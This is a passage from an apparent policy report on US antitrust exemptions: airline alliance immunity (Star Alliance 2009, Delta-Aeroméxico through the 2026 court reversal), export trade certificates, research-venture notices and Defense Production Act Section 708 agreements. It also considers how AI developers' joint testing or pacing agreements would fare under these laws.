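The department can also attach conditions to immunity. It may exclude named routes (a carve-out), so that the partners must still set prices independently on those routes. At crowded airports it may make them give up slots, which are permissions to take off or land at a particular time. It may also set an expiry date or require periodic reports. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for more openness about how the department monitors the effects of the immunity it grants.

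For decades the department has also wanted an open-skies agreement with the foreign airline's country before it considers immunity. These agreements let airlines choose their own routes, prices and number of flights. The policy makes sense for competition, because high fares attract new airlines only if those airlines are allowed to enter the market. It also gives foreign governments a reason to open their markets. When Mexico negotiated such an agreement in 2014, its officials stressed that they wanted immunity to be available to Mexican carriers.

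### The Star Alliance case of 2009

In July 2008 Continental Airlines applied to join the Star Alliance airlines that had antitrust immunity. It also planned a closer joint venture with three alliance members, United, Lufthansa and Air Canada, in which the four would share revenue and decide together how many seats to fly. By March 2009 Senator John Cornyn was impatient, and he told Christine Varney, the nominee to head the Antitrust Division, that the Justice and Transportation Departments had had enough time to review the application (Varney 2009, *Answers to Questions for the Record*).

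The Transportation Department tentatively approved the application in April. Business Travel News reported that the department missed its May 31 deadline for a final order because the Justice Department wanted to comment. On June 26 the Justice Department filed a 55-page objection. It proposed immunity for transatlantic flights only, with carve-outs on the routes where harm was most likely. The airlines had argued that a stronger Star Alliance would compete better with the other two global alliances. The Justice Department replied that few, if any, of the corporate travel managers it had interviewed wanted more competition between alliances.

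The airlines answered on July 6, and the Transportation Department granted immunity four days later. It predicted "substantial new service options and fare benefits for consumers", as quoted in *Continental can join Star Alliance* (2009) by the aviation research firm CAPA. The department excluded several routes, including New York to Copenhagen, Lisbon and Stockholm, and Houston to Toronto, and gave the airlines 18 months to put the venture into effect.

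Accounts differ on how far the Justice Department got its way. Business Travel News wrote that the Transportation Department had heeded its request for carve-outs. *DOT and DOJ Provide Differing Views on Application by Continental Airlines*, from the consulting firm Economists Incorporated, emphasized that the Justice Department had recommended much more limited immunity. Both can be right, because the objection changed the conditions of the grant without preventing it. With a detailed case, the Justice Department could win protection for particular routes, but as an adviser it could not make the Transportation Department accept its view of the whole alliance.

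Carve-outs also protect competition less than they appear to. Two airlines that share revenue and plan schedules together across the Atlantic have little reason to compete hard for passengers on the one route excluded from their immunity.

In October 2009 the leaders of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, Herb Kohl and Orrin Hatch, responded to the dispute by telling the Transportation Secretary that they would examine whether his department should have the final say on antitrust immunity. A House bill, H.R. 831, would have ended each grant of immunity after three years unless the department renewed it. The bill did not become law, and the department kept its power.

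### Why connecting fares fall and nonstop fares rise

The economic case for immunity concerns trips that need two airlines. Suppose one airline flies from Denver to Frankfurt and another from Frankfurt to Kraków, and each leg costs $200 per passenger. The number of travelers each month is 1,000 minus the total fare in dollars. If each airline sets its own price, each will charge $400, and 200 people will pay $800. If one airline cut its price by $50, it would lose $2,500 in profit and its partner would gain $10,000 from the extra passengers, so neither airline cuts. If they set one fare together, they will charge $700, carry 300 people and earn more in total. Economists call the problem with separate prices double marginalization, because each airline adds its own markup.

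The result reverses when both airlines fly the same nonstop route, because each then takes passengers from the other. Suppose demand is the same and the flight costs $400 per passenger.

| | Airlines decide separately | Airlines decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting trip, one leg each | $800 | $700 |
| Nonstop route that both fly | $600 | $700 |

The nonstop figures assume that each airline chooses how many seats to fly and no third airline enters.

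Studies of ticket data support both parts of this theory but differ on how much immunity itself contributes. In *The Price Effects of International Airline Alliances* (2000), Jan Brueckner and Tom Whalen used a large government sample of tickets and found that alliance partners charged about 25 percent less for connecting trips than airlines that did not cooperate. They also estimated that an alliance between former competitors would raise fares by about 5 percent on routes between the partners' hubs, but this result was not statistically significant.

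Brueckner's *International Airfares in the Age of Alliances* (2003) estimated separately how codesharing and immunity affect connecting fares. Codesharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number, lowered fares by 8 to 17 percent. Immunity lowered them by 13 to 21 percent, and the two together by 17 to 30 percent. Airlines can codeshare without immunity, so immunity may account for only 9 to 13 percentage points of the combined reduction.

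In a 2011 paper on transatlantic fares, Justice Department economists William Gillespie and Oliver Richard found that nonstop flights cost more on routes with fewer independent competitors, and that immunity in effect removed a competitor on routes that both partners had flown. They also found that alliance partners without immunity already priced connecting trips about as efficiently as immunized ones. If so, immunity raises fares for travelers on overlapping nonstop routes and does little for connecting travelers.

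None of these studies is an experiment, so they may overstate the benefits of immunity. Airlines choose partners whose networks fit well, and those partners might have offered low connecting fares without immunity. The evidence that cooperation lowers connecting fares is strong, but the evidence that immunity itself lowers them is weaker. The Justice Department's position in 2009, immunity for the joint network with exclusions where the partners overlap, fits this evidence fairly well.

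### How Delta and Aeroméxico got immunity

Delta and Aeroméxico applied on March 31, 2015, for permission to run their flights between the United States and Mexico as one business. The Transportation Department paused the case until the two countries had a full open-skies agreement. According to *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (Branch, 2026), the department then examined 1,687 pairs of cities and predicted that the venture would add a viable competitor in 15 markets and remove one only in small markets with less than 1 percent of passengers.

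The exception was Benito Juárez, Mexico City's main airport, where the partners would hold almost half of the slots and rivals could not easily get any. The department granted immunity on December 14, 2016, more than 20 months after the application. The Department of Transportation's *Supplemental Order to Show Cause* (2025) explains that the airlines had to give up 24 slot pairs in Mexico City and four at New York's Kennedy airport to low-cost competitors. The immunity would last five years, after which the airlines would have to reapply.

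The airlines argued that the time limit was unnecessary because the department could withdraw immunity at any time. In 2020 the department refused to drop the requirement for a new application but postponed it until March 2022, citing the pandemic among other reasons. The old immunity would continue while the new application was pending. The airlines applied on time, and two weeks later the department suspended the case, so the five-year grant continued without an end date.

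In July 2023 the department suspended a second application for immunity, from Allegiant, an American low-cost airline, and Viva Aerobus, a Mexican one. Unlike the airlines in the first case, these two had no earlier grant, so the suspension left them without immunity. They complained that the delay was unfair and costly to consumers.

### The 2025 withdrawal

From 2022 the Mexican government reduced flights at Benito Juárez and took slots from U.S. airlines. In 2023 it ordered cargo-only airlines to leave the airport. The department considered these steps breaches of the open-skies agreement. It proposed ending the immunity in January 2024. After objections that its reasoning was inadequate, it published a longer version in July 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment.

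The department issued its final order on September 15, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The airlines attached it to their Eleventh Circuit petition in *Delta Air Lines, et al v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2025). The department found that the partners now held about 60 percent of the slots at Benito Juárez and could move flights between them in ways that rivals could not. They could also coordinate the cargo carried on their passenger planes after the cargo airlines had left. It also found that the venture had grown more slowly than its competitors and that fewer passengers were connecting through Mexico City than before it began. The last two findings bore directly on the case for immunity, which depends on connecting traffic.

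This time the Justice Department supported withdrawal, as did American Airlines. United took no position. Delta and Aeroméxico replied that the venture supported nearly 4,000 American jobs and that withdrawal could eliminate up to $800 million a year in consumer benefits. These were the airlines' own figures, and some of the flights would surely have continued, since Delta owned 20 percent of Aeroméxico and could still codeshare with it.

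The Department of Transportation considered removing only Mexico City or cargo from the immunity, as it had done with routes in the Star case, but decided to end the whole venture. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Enforces America First Agenda* (2025), emphasized Mexico's failure to follow the aviation agreement. The withdrawal therefore served partly to pressure the Mexican government, although the two airlines had not made the decisions the department objected to.

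### The court's reversal and the position in late 2026

The airlines asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta to review the order. On November 12, 2025, the court suspended the order until it could rule (Bloomberg Law, *US Order to Dissolve Delta, Aeromexico Pact Paused by Court*, 2025), so the partners did not have to dissolve the venture.

On August 20, 2026, the court threw out the order. Judge Elizabeth Branch, writing for the majority, gave two reasons. The first was that the department had always assessed alliances across whole networks, countries and pairs of cities, but this time relied on one airport with 21 percent of US-Mexico flights. It had not explained the change or why its 2016 analysis was still accurate. The broader method had helped airlines win approval, and in 2010 the department had rejected a request to judge an alliance only by harm on particular routes.

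The second reason was that the department had treated Mexico more strictly than Japan. The department had called open skies "necessary" for immunity, yet in 2010 it had approved two ventures that flew to Tokyo's Haneda airport, which the US-Japan agreement partly excluded. The department answered that Japan had cooperated and conditions at Haneda had improved, but the court held that this did not explain why it had demanded full compliance only from Mexico.

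Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed with the second reason but not the first. She argued that a department knows nothing about how a venture will work when it receives a new application, but after supervising the venture for years it can concentrate on the problems it identified at the start. Her argument is the better one on practicality, because an understaffed agency will seldom attempt withdrawal if it takes as much analysis as approval. But the majority allowed the department to do less analysis if it gave a reasonable explanation, and the department could have avoided much of the trouble by updating its 2016 figures.

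The court did not decide whether the venture harms competition. *Court overturns DOT termination of Delta-Aeromexico pact*, an article on the travel website The Points Guy, gives airlines' shares of seats between the United States and Mexico for the year to August 2026. Delta and Aeroméxico together had just under 20 percent, American had just over 20 percent, and the Mexican low-cost airline Volaris had 19 percent. The market as a whole looks competitive on those figures, but they are of little use for judging competition in Mexico City, where the partners' slots matter most.

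Either side could ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates DOT Order Withdrawing Delta-Aeromexico Antitrust Immunity* (2026), and the department could also try again to withdraw the immunity, with a fuller study. Its reasons for withdrawal have weakened. In October 2026 it revoked a separate order that had restricted Mexican airlines' schedules, finding that Mexico had addressed its concerns, according to CAPA's *US DoT revokes order restricting services between Mexico and the US* (2026). In September a Delta executive had said that Delta and Aeromexico were integrating "at an extremely fast pace". The department had granted the immunity for five years, and by then it had lasted almost ten.

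## Export certificates and research-venture notices in the United States, 1982 to today

The Transportation Department can give airlines antitrust immunity over the Justice Department's objections. A 1982 law lets the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, issue certificates that protect named export activities from most antitrust suits, but only if the Justice Department agrees. Under a 1984 law, rivals that send the government a short notice of a joint research venture face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust case over it, and no official has to approve the venture.

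### The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918

Exporters already had an antitrust exemption under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which let competitors form an association to sell abroad, and even agree on export prices, if the association did nothing but export. Under conditions still in force in *15 USC 62*, the association may not restrain trade inside the United States, hold back an American competitor's exports, or artificially raise or lower American prices.

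An association had to register with the FTC, but registration gave it no immunity. In *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige* (1987), Judge Gibbons described this as one perceived defect of the law. Members found out only after somebody sued whether they had stayed within the exemption. In 1945 the Supreme Court let the Justice Department sue an association of alkali exporters without waiting for the FTC to act. In 1950 a federal court held that the exemption did not cover joint factories abroad. In 1968 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to fertilizer that American taxpayers had bought as foreign aid. The exemption never covered services.

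A national commission on the antitrust laws recommended repealing the act in 1979. It found that the act had not materially promoted exports in more than sixty years, and that export associations engaged mostly in "traditional cartel activities". Congress left the act in force, but few exporters use it. By May 2005 only seven associations were registered.

Rising trade deficits persuaded Congress to try again. In 1980 the Senate passed a bill that would have let Webb-Pomerene associations get advance certification, according to a law article on *The Export Trading Company Act of 1982*. The later House bill would have had the Attorney General issue binding opinions to exporters, while the Senate wanted the Commerce Department to grant the exemptions. The two chambers compromised by letting Commerce decide and giving Justice a veto.

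### From application to certificate

Title III of the *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* lets any American resident, company, association, or state or local government apply for an export trade certificate of review. Foreign companies can't apply, but they can be members of an American applicant's certificate. Applying is voluntary and free. The applicant describes exactly what it wants to do, notes any antitrust concern each activity raises, and supplies its members' domestic and export sales for the past two years and an estimate of the total American market.

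The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. The act and the regulations in the agency's *Export Trading Company Act* set the timetable. Officials have five working days to decide whether an application is complete. If they do nothing, the application counts as submitted on the sixth day, and the 90-day limit begins.

1. Within 7 days, Commerce sends the application to the Justice Department, along with any information it has about the applicant's market share.
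2. Within 10 days, it sends a summary to the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Outsiders then have 20 days from publication to comment.
3. By day 60, it gives Justice a draft certificate.
4. By day 80, Justice must object and give its reasons. If it does not respond, the regulations treat it as having agreed.
5. By day 90, Commerce decides.

If the summary appears on day 14, comments close on day 34, and Commerce has 26 days to read them and finish its draft. Officials can get more time by requesting more information in writing, which pauses the deadline until both departments are satisfied with the answer, or by having the applicant agree to an extension of up to 30 days. An exporter with an urgent deadline, such as a foreign bid, can ask for a decision in 45 days. Even in urgent cases, Commerce may not issue a certificate less than 30 days after publishing the summary.

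Justice is treated as consenting if it does not answer a draft certificate in time, but under the act an applicant does not automatically receive a certificate if Commerce misses its deadline. A firm that asks Justice for a business review letter can never treat silence as approval.

The act also protects unsuccessful applicants. Commerce must explain a refusal, and the applicant has 30 days to ask it to reconsider. The applicant can also demand its documents back, and nobody can use the refusal as evidence in an antitrust case. Applicants therefore avoid one of the risks of asking for a business review letter. Information that exporters submit is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and officials may disclose confidential business information only in a few situations, such as a request from Congress or a court case. The certificate is public.

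### After the certificate

A certificate holder must promptly report any relevant change and file an annual report within 45 days of each anniversary. To add a member or an activity, it applies for an amendment, which goes through the same review as a new application. An approved amendment takes effect from the day the application counted as submitted, so a slow review does less harm to the holder.

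If Commerce or Justice concludes that the holder's conduct no longer meets the legal standards, Commerce must revoke or narrow the certificate. The holder first receives a letter setting out the facts and has 30 days to reply. Under the regulations, a failure to reply counts as an admission. The revocation takes effect 30 to 90 days after the final decision. The holder remains protected for what it did while the certificate was in force, unless it obtained the certificate by fraud, which makes the certificate void from the start.

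The Justice Department has more power here than it has over airlines, because it can block a certificate at the start and force its withdrawal later. But the act bars the department from sending its usual compulsory demand for documents to a certificate holder it is investigating. The Commerce Department can request the information instead, and can revoke the certificate if the holder refuses.

The revocations Commerce has announced have typically involved holders that stopped filing annual reports. Outsiders have had little chance to see how the departments would handle a certificate that had begun to cause harm.

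### Four standards

Commerce must issue a certificate to an applicant that shows that its export activities will meet all four of these standards.

1. They will not substantially lessen competition or restrain trade in the United States, or substantially restrain a competitor's exports.
2. They will not unreasonably raise, stabilize or depress American prices for the kind of goods or services exported.
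3. They will not amount to unfair methods of competition against other exporters of the same kind of goods or services.
4. They will not include anything likely to bring the exports back to the United States for sale or use.

The standards don't count harm to foreign buyers. If four American manufacturers agree on the price they will charge in Japan, officials can't refuse them a certificate on the grounds that Japanese customers may pay more. Applicants also don't have to show that their plans will increase exports. Congress had already decided that exports were good for the country, and it asked officials only to check for harm at home. Australian officials, by contrast, weigh the public benefits of each agreement.

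The departments mostly look for spillover, the term used in the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act: Guidelines* for cases where competitors who meet to discuss exports also begin to coordinate their American prices. Officials start by treating the participants as if they had merged. A common measure of a merger's effect is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. The guidelines give the example of 20 equal-sized firms, four of which form an export venture. Each has 5 percent of the market, so the index is 20 × 25, or 500. If the four merged, their combined share would be 20 percent, and the index would rise to 400 + 16 × 25, or 800. That is still low, so the departments would certify the venture without much further study.

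In a more concentrated market, officials also consider how easily new firms can enter, whether the buyers are large, and whether the members have coordinated prices before. They may refuse the certificate or attach conditions, most often a ban on exchanging sensitive information about the American market. Joint manufacturing in the United States is normally ineligible for a certificate, even if every unit is exported, because the departments don't regard manufacturing as export trade.

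### What a certificate protects

If conduct is described in the certificate and complies with its terms, the protection depends on who sues. Federal and state governments cannot bring criminal or civil antitrust suits over that conduct, with one exception. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct "threatening clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". Because of this exception, the guidelines call the protection "virtual immunity". Judge Gibbons noted in 1987 that nobody yet knew what standards a court would apply in a suit by the Attorney General.

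Private plaintiffs can still sue, but on worse terms than usual:

- They must show that the conduct fails the four standards, and the court presumes that it meets them.
- They can recover only their actual loss, with interest, costs and legal fees.
- They must sue within two years of learning of the failure, and never more than four years after their claim arose.
- If the court finds that the conduct met the standards, they must pay the holder's legal costs.

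Suppose a chemical trader believes that certified exporters cost it $1 million, and each side would spend $400,000 on a lawsuit. In an ordinary antitrust case with a 30 percent chance of winning, the trader could expect to gain $900,000 from treble damages and lose $280,000 in legal fees, a net gain of $620,000. Against certified exporters, it could recover only single damages and would have to pay both sides' fees if it lost. If the presumption of legality also halved its chance of winning to 15 percent, it could expect to gain $150,000 and lose $680,000, a net loss of $530,000, so it would almost certainly not sue.

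A certificate therefore combines two of the degrees of protection, immunity against governments and reduced damages against everyone else. It deters private suits more than the words "single damages" suggest. It does not protect conduct outside its terms or firms it does not name.

American certificates also give no protection under foreign competition law. In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that European competition law could apply to foreign wood pulp producers that sold in Europe at agreed prices. These included American producers whose export association was exempt from American antitrust law under the Webb-Pomerene Act.

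### Horizons v. Baldrige

An application from four large chemical makers, B.F. Goodrich, Kaiser, Occidental and Vulcan, led to the program's first court challenge. The companies formed a joint venture, Chlor/Alkali Producers International, to export chlorine and caustic soda. They planned to set export prices and quantities jointly and divide foreign markets. Their application counted as submitted on November 1, 1984. They asked for a quick decision so that they could bid for contracts in Australia, but withdrew the request when the Justice Department said it could not finish in time. The Commerce Department issued the certificate 85 days after the submission date, on January 25, 1985.

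Commerce's economists found the American markets for caustic soda and chlorine highly concentrated. But in the regions concerned, the four firms together had only 14 percent of the caustic soda market and 11 percent of the chlorine market, and treating them as merged raised the concentration index by only 140 and 93 points. The certificate required a lawyer to attend any discussion of prices, sales or contracts and keep a full record. It also barred the members from discussing American prices or output, and they could not add a member unless Commerce amended the certificate.

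Two small trading companies, Horizons and Kenchem, sued the Commerce Secretary and the Attorney General, although they had not commented on the application. They argued that the chemical makers had a long history of antitrust violations, and they used the lawsuit to gather evidence of a continuing price-fixing conspiracy. They also thought it suspicious that the certificate covered chlorine, which is dangerous to ship. The industry had exported about 1 percent of the chlorine it sold in 1983.

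In *Horizons International, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1986), the trial judge, Katz, agreed that the departments had overlooked important questions. He canceled the certificate and told the departments to consider the new evidence. A year later the appeals court reversed him. It held that a judge reviewing a certificate must look at the information the departments had when they decided, and may not hold what amounts to a new trial. Congress had given officials 90 days to decide, and a court would undermine that deadline if it required them to examine evidence nobody had sent them. The appeals court also accepted that the Justice Department had consented by sending no written recommendation.

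The decision made certificates more reliable, as they were meant to be. It also made the 20-day comment period very important to outsiders, because a small trader that misses a notice in the Federal Register cannot introduce its evidence later in a challenge to the certificate. The trader can still sue the exporters, with full access to their documents, but it faces the presumption of legality and the risk of paying their legal fees. Few outsiders could gather proof of a secret conspiracy in 20 days, so the departments depend heavily on what applicants tell them and on interviews the departments conduct.

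### Who holds certificates

There were 69 certificate holders in 2024, according to the International Trade Administration's *Supporting Statement*, a filing about the program's paperwork. It estimated that about nine applications would be filed each year, that each would take the applicant 32 hours, and that an annual report would take two. The office that runs the program spent about $100,000 a year on it, including $90,000 on salaries, or roughly $11,000 per expected application. That figure leaves out the Justice Department's staff and apparently Commerce's own lawyers, but the program is clearly small.

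The main holders are trade associations, farm groups and cooperatives, export companies, and bodies linked to states, counties and ports, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*. One certificate can cover many firms. Northwest Fruit Exporters listed 71 members in an application that counted as submitted on July 25, 2025, as PRIA's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales* reports. (PRIA is a website that summarizes federal notices.)

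Most of the recent activity is small changes to old certificates. In February 2025 the California Almond Export Association applied to add one member, Treehouse California Almonds, and drop another, according to PRIA's *California Almond Group Updates Export Trade Certificate for Smoother Overseas Deals* (2025). An amended certificate followed on July 22, according to PRIA's *Almond Exporters Score Updated Trade Certificate Boost*. The fruit exporters' application number, 84-36A12, seems to mean the 36th amendment to a 1984 certificate, and the almond growers' number, 99-16A05, the 16th amendment to a 1999 one.

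Even these routine changes can take longer than 90 days. The fruit exporters' amendment came through on January 6, 2026, according to PRIA, which was 165 days after submission. A 43-day federal government shutdown fell within that time, and requests for information may have paused the 90-day period. The almond certificate came 154 days after the public notice. Since amendments are backdated, neither group lost much, but a new applicant trying to win a contract would have had to wait.

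Some holders use certificates to manage trade quotas. A foreign government may admit a fixed tonnage of American rice at a low duty, and exporters must then divide the right to ship it, which would normally be an illegal allocation of the market. *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates*, which Commerce prepared for the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a body Congress set up to review the antitrust laws, lists three certificates used this way in the mid-2000s. They covered rice for the European Union, 250,000 metric tons of corn syrup for Mexico, and chicken leg quarters for Central America and the Dominican Republic. Commerce amended the rice certificate again in July 2025, according to the International Trade Administration.

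Commerce also told the commission that companies with certificates exported $12.7 billion of goods in 2001, $14.3 billion in 2002 and $11.3 billion in 2003, about 2 percent of all American exports, or 7 to 9 percent of those by small and medium-sized firms. The figures include everything those companies sold abroad, much of which they would have sold anyway. Commerce admitted that it was "virtually impossible" to measure how much the certificates had added, and relied on letters from holders who said they needed them. Those letters are weak evidence of the program's effect on trade, though the quota associations clearly need legal protection.

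### Why so few firms apply

Alden Abbott, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, predicted as soon as the act became law that few exporters would use the certificates. In *Missing the Boat on Export Trading Companies* (Abbott 1982), he argued that certificate holders would take on reporting duties and supervision in return for narrow protection. An exporter that wanted to change its plans would have to apply again. Private plaintiffs would also gain a claim for "unfair methods of competition", which only the FTC could bring under existing federal law. He concluded that exporters who wanted flexibility "will have every incentive to avoid certification".

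He was right about the numbers but probably overstated the legal danger. Plaintiffs bringing the private claim he worried about can recover only single damages, face a presumption in the exporter's favor and risk having to pay the exporter's legal fees, so few would choose it over a treble-damages case. The paperwork also doesn't look like a heavy burden, at a published estimate of 32 hours for an application and two for a report, although these figures exclude lawyers' fees and the time spent answering questions.

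Title IV of the same act, the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act, probably did more to reduce demand for certificates. It exempts export conduct from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce or on another American exporter. Exporters whose cooperation affects only foreign customers therefore have a defense without filing anything. Those whose cooperation might affect American prices have more reason to want a certificate, but they are also the most likely to be refused one or given strict conditions. Abbott thought Title IV would make little difference because courts already tended to require a direct effect. If so, exporters had little to fear even before the act, which would also explain why few of them wanted a certificate.

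The small caseload has let a few officials run the program cheaply. The departments have shared decisions for decades, and Congress could copy that arrangement for AI agreements. But reviewing farm groups that sell almonds and apples has given the departments little experience with agreements that mainly affect the domestic market.

### Research ventures: notice without approval

In the early 1980s, many American electronics companies feared that Japanese rivals, which did some of their research jointly with government support, would overtake them. The American companies said that the threat of treble damages discouraged similar projects in the United States. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, a lighter approach than another certificate. The act changed how courts judge joint research and the damages they can award.

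The act requires courts to judge a covered research venture under the rule of reason rather than condemn it as illegal per se, even in a case under a similar state law. The venture does not have to file anything to get this protection. A venture that notifies the government also faces lower damages. If it loses a case over conduct covered by the notice, it pays the plaintiff's actual loss, interest and costs instead of treble damages. A defendant that wins can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or made in bad faith.

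A party to the venture sends the notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a short version in the Federal Register. Single damages apply from publication, or after the 30 days if neither agency has published it. The members must report later changes in membership within 90 days. The agencies do not assess the venture at this stage, and they can investigate or sue at any time.

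Congress widened the law twice, first in 1993, when it added joint production and renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The law limits the liability of a production venture's members to single damages only if the venture's main factories are in the United States and any foreign parent company comes from a country that treats American firms fairly under its own antitrust law.

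In 2004 Congress extended the notice law to organizations that write technical standards. In a 1982 case, the Supreme Court had held one of them, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable for treble damages. Many states and cities had made the society's boiler safety code law, and the society gave an official interpretation of the code that cast doubt on a safety device made by a small company, Hydrolevel. A vice president of a competitor, who sat on the subcommittee responsible, had helped draft the inquiry that prompted the interpretation, and the competitor's salesmen used it to tell customers that the device was unsafe. Under the 2004 law, a standards organization that files a notice faces only single damages. Companies whose employees help write the standard still face treble damages if they stand to benefit directly, so a notice from the society would not have reduced the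 damages for Hydrolevel's competitor.

| | Certificate of review | Research or production notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce decides, with Justice's consent | Justice and the FTC receive it, and one publishes |
| When the firms file | Before they can rely on it | Up to 90 days after signing |
| Test at filing | The four standards | None |
| Time until protection | 90 days, often longer in practice | 30 days at most |
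| Government suits | Barred, with one exception | Allowed, under the rule of reason |
| Private suits | Single damages and a presumption of legality | Single damages, under the rule of reason |

Many more firms have used the notices than the certificates. Researchers counted roughly 900 research joint ventures in the Federal Register from 1985 to 2003, with a peak of more than 100 new ones in 1995. The ventures include Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers that the federal government helped fund, and many groups that share the cost of testing engines or reducing pollution. Notices of membership changes still appear regularly. The count doesn't show how many ventures would have gone ahead without the law, but filing costs almost nothing, so a venture with even a small risk of a lawsuit has reason to file.

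AI companies already use the system. MLCommons, an association of technology companies and universities that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, filed its first notice in September 2020 and has reported membership changes since. Its members include direct competitors, and it designs and runs common tests, which is the kind of activity the act was written to encourage.

### Why production limits fall outside the research law

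The law defines a joint venture by its purpose, which can include experiments, the development and testing of engineering techniques, the exchange and analysis of research information, and the venture's own production of goods or services. The definition excludes certain conduct. Members may not use the venture to divide markets, restrict the marketing of their own products, or exchange price and cost information that the venture does not reasonably need. They also may not restrict what each of them produces outside the venture, or stop one another from doing other research, except where reasonably needed to protect shared confidential information.

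Three AI developers might set up a joint laboratory that tests each company's models for dangerous abilities and shares the results. If they notify the agencies within 90 days, a court will judge the laboratory under the rule of reason, and they will face single damages. They might also agree not to release a model until the laboratory has finished testing it, and not to train a model above a certain size for a year. The first promise restricts the marketing of each company's own product, and the second restricts each company's own research. The law's protections exclude both, so a court could treat them as ordinary agreements to limit output, with treble damages and possibly the per se rule.

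The law would cover more of the plan if the developers built the model together, because a venture may set its own output. They would then have to give up competing on that model, and they still could not agree to limit the models each builds alone. A pacing agreement consists almost entirely of such limits, so another law would have to protect its members.

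## Fast and interim approval in emergencies, 1950 to 2026

The Commerce Department has taken about five months even to amend an existing export certificate, but when a country runs short of fuel, medical supplies or missiles, rival suppliers may need to divide scarce stock or share storage within days. In the United States, officials can organize an agreement themselves under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 and supervise it closely. In Australia, firms apply to the ACCC, which can grant interim approval within a day or two and review the plan afterwards.

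### How officials set up a Section 708 agreement

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to mobilize industry for war, and Section 708 lets competitors cooperate at the government's request. The FTC's example is companies agreeing to make ships available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. The original law let the president approve such agreements. In 1975 Congress added a detailed procedure, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. The current procedure, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, has five main steps.

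1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom he has delegated the power, finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official or a deputy chairs and that representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. The official announces each meeting in the Federal Register seven days ahead. Outsiders may attend unless the subject is one that the federal open-meetings law lets agencies discuss in private.
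4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none. The finding appears in the Federal Register.

The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the Attorney General make their findings again. Before 2009 the limit was two years.

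The Attorney General has more power here than under the export certificate program, where the Justice Department's silence counts as consent. A Section 708 agreement cannot take effect without a finding by the Attorney General. Companies cannot apply for such an agreement, because the law protects only those that the president or his delegate initiates.

The first meeting cannot take place until ten days after the official consults the Attorney General, or 17 days if the official publishes the notice only after those ten days. Since 2009 the president has been able to waive the consultation if an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, but he must personally decide that a specific agreement is necessary. Officials also need general rules on how companies develop and carry out agreements. New rules take at least 30 days to come into force, but officials don't have to write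 them for each agreement. One set, in the eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*, was in force in August 2026.

The research-venture law withholds its benefits from members that limit their separate output. Section 708 has no list of excluded conduct, so in principle an agreement could include a limit on output if the Attorney General found that no milder measure would work.

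### A defense that companies must prove

Section 708 gives companies a defense in court against criminal charges, civil suits and claims under similar state laws, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing. A company that relies on the defense must prove that it followed the law and the rules, that the approved agreement covered what it did, and that the president or his delegate authorized and "actively supervised" the agreement. The defense also covers the talks at which companies draft an agreement.

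Suppose three mask makers have an approved plan to divide hospital orders by region so that no hospital goes without masks. A hospital that could have bought more cheaply from a maker outside its region sues them. The makers should win if their records show that the plan included the division and that an official supervised it. If they also agreed on the price of masks for shops, which the plan did not mention, they would owe treble damages for that agreement. An exporter with a certificate is in a better position because the court presumes that its conduct was legal.

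A plaintiff can also defeat the defense by showing that a company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Before a 1991 amendment, the company had to have acted in good faith. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives describes the 1991 changes as restoring immunity for emergency actions that the president initiates.

Another section of the Act protects companies from damages for obeying a government order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But under Section 708, nothing else in the Act creates an antitrust defense. So a company probably can't avoid the procedure by persuading an official to order it to cooperate with its rivals.

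Once an agreement is running, a federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry it out. The companies must keep minutes and other records and let the Justice Department and the FTC inspect them. The public can read the records, apart from secret or commercially confidential parts, and can ask a federal court in Washington to order the release of anything officials have wrongly withheld. The Attorney General or the sponsoring official can end or change the agreement at any time. The companies then lose protection immediately, but only for what they do afterwards.

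### Section 708 in the pandemic and in 2026

On March 27, 2020, the president delegated his Section 708 powers over the COVID-19 response to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Homeland Security Department, used them that year for a voluntary agreement on medical supplies. The law already covered a pandemic response because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains, the Act's definition of national defense includes preparing for, responding to and recovering from national emergencies.

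Some parts of the Act are temporary, but the notes to Section 708 in Counsel Stack give no end date, and the government used the section again in 2026. In a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated June 11, President Trump made the required finding in the statute's words, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The war with Iran had used up large numbers of American missiles, and Trump wrote that fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks made it difficult to produce more. Hegseth denied that the stockpile was in crisis.

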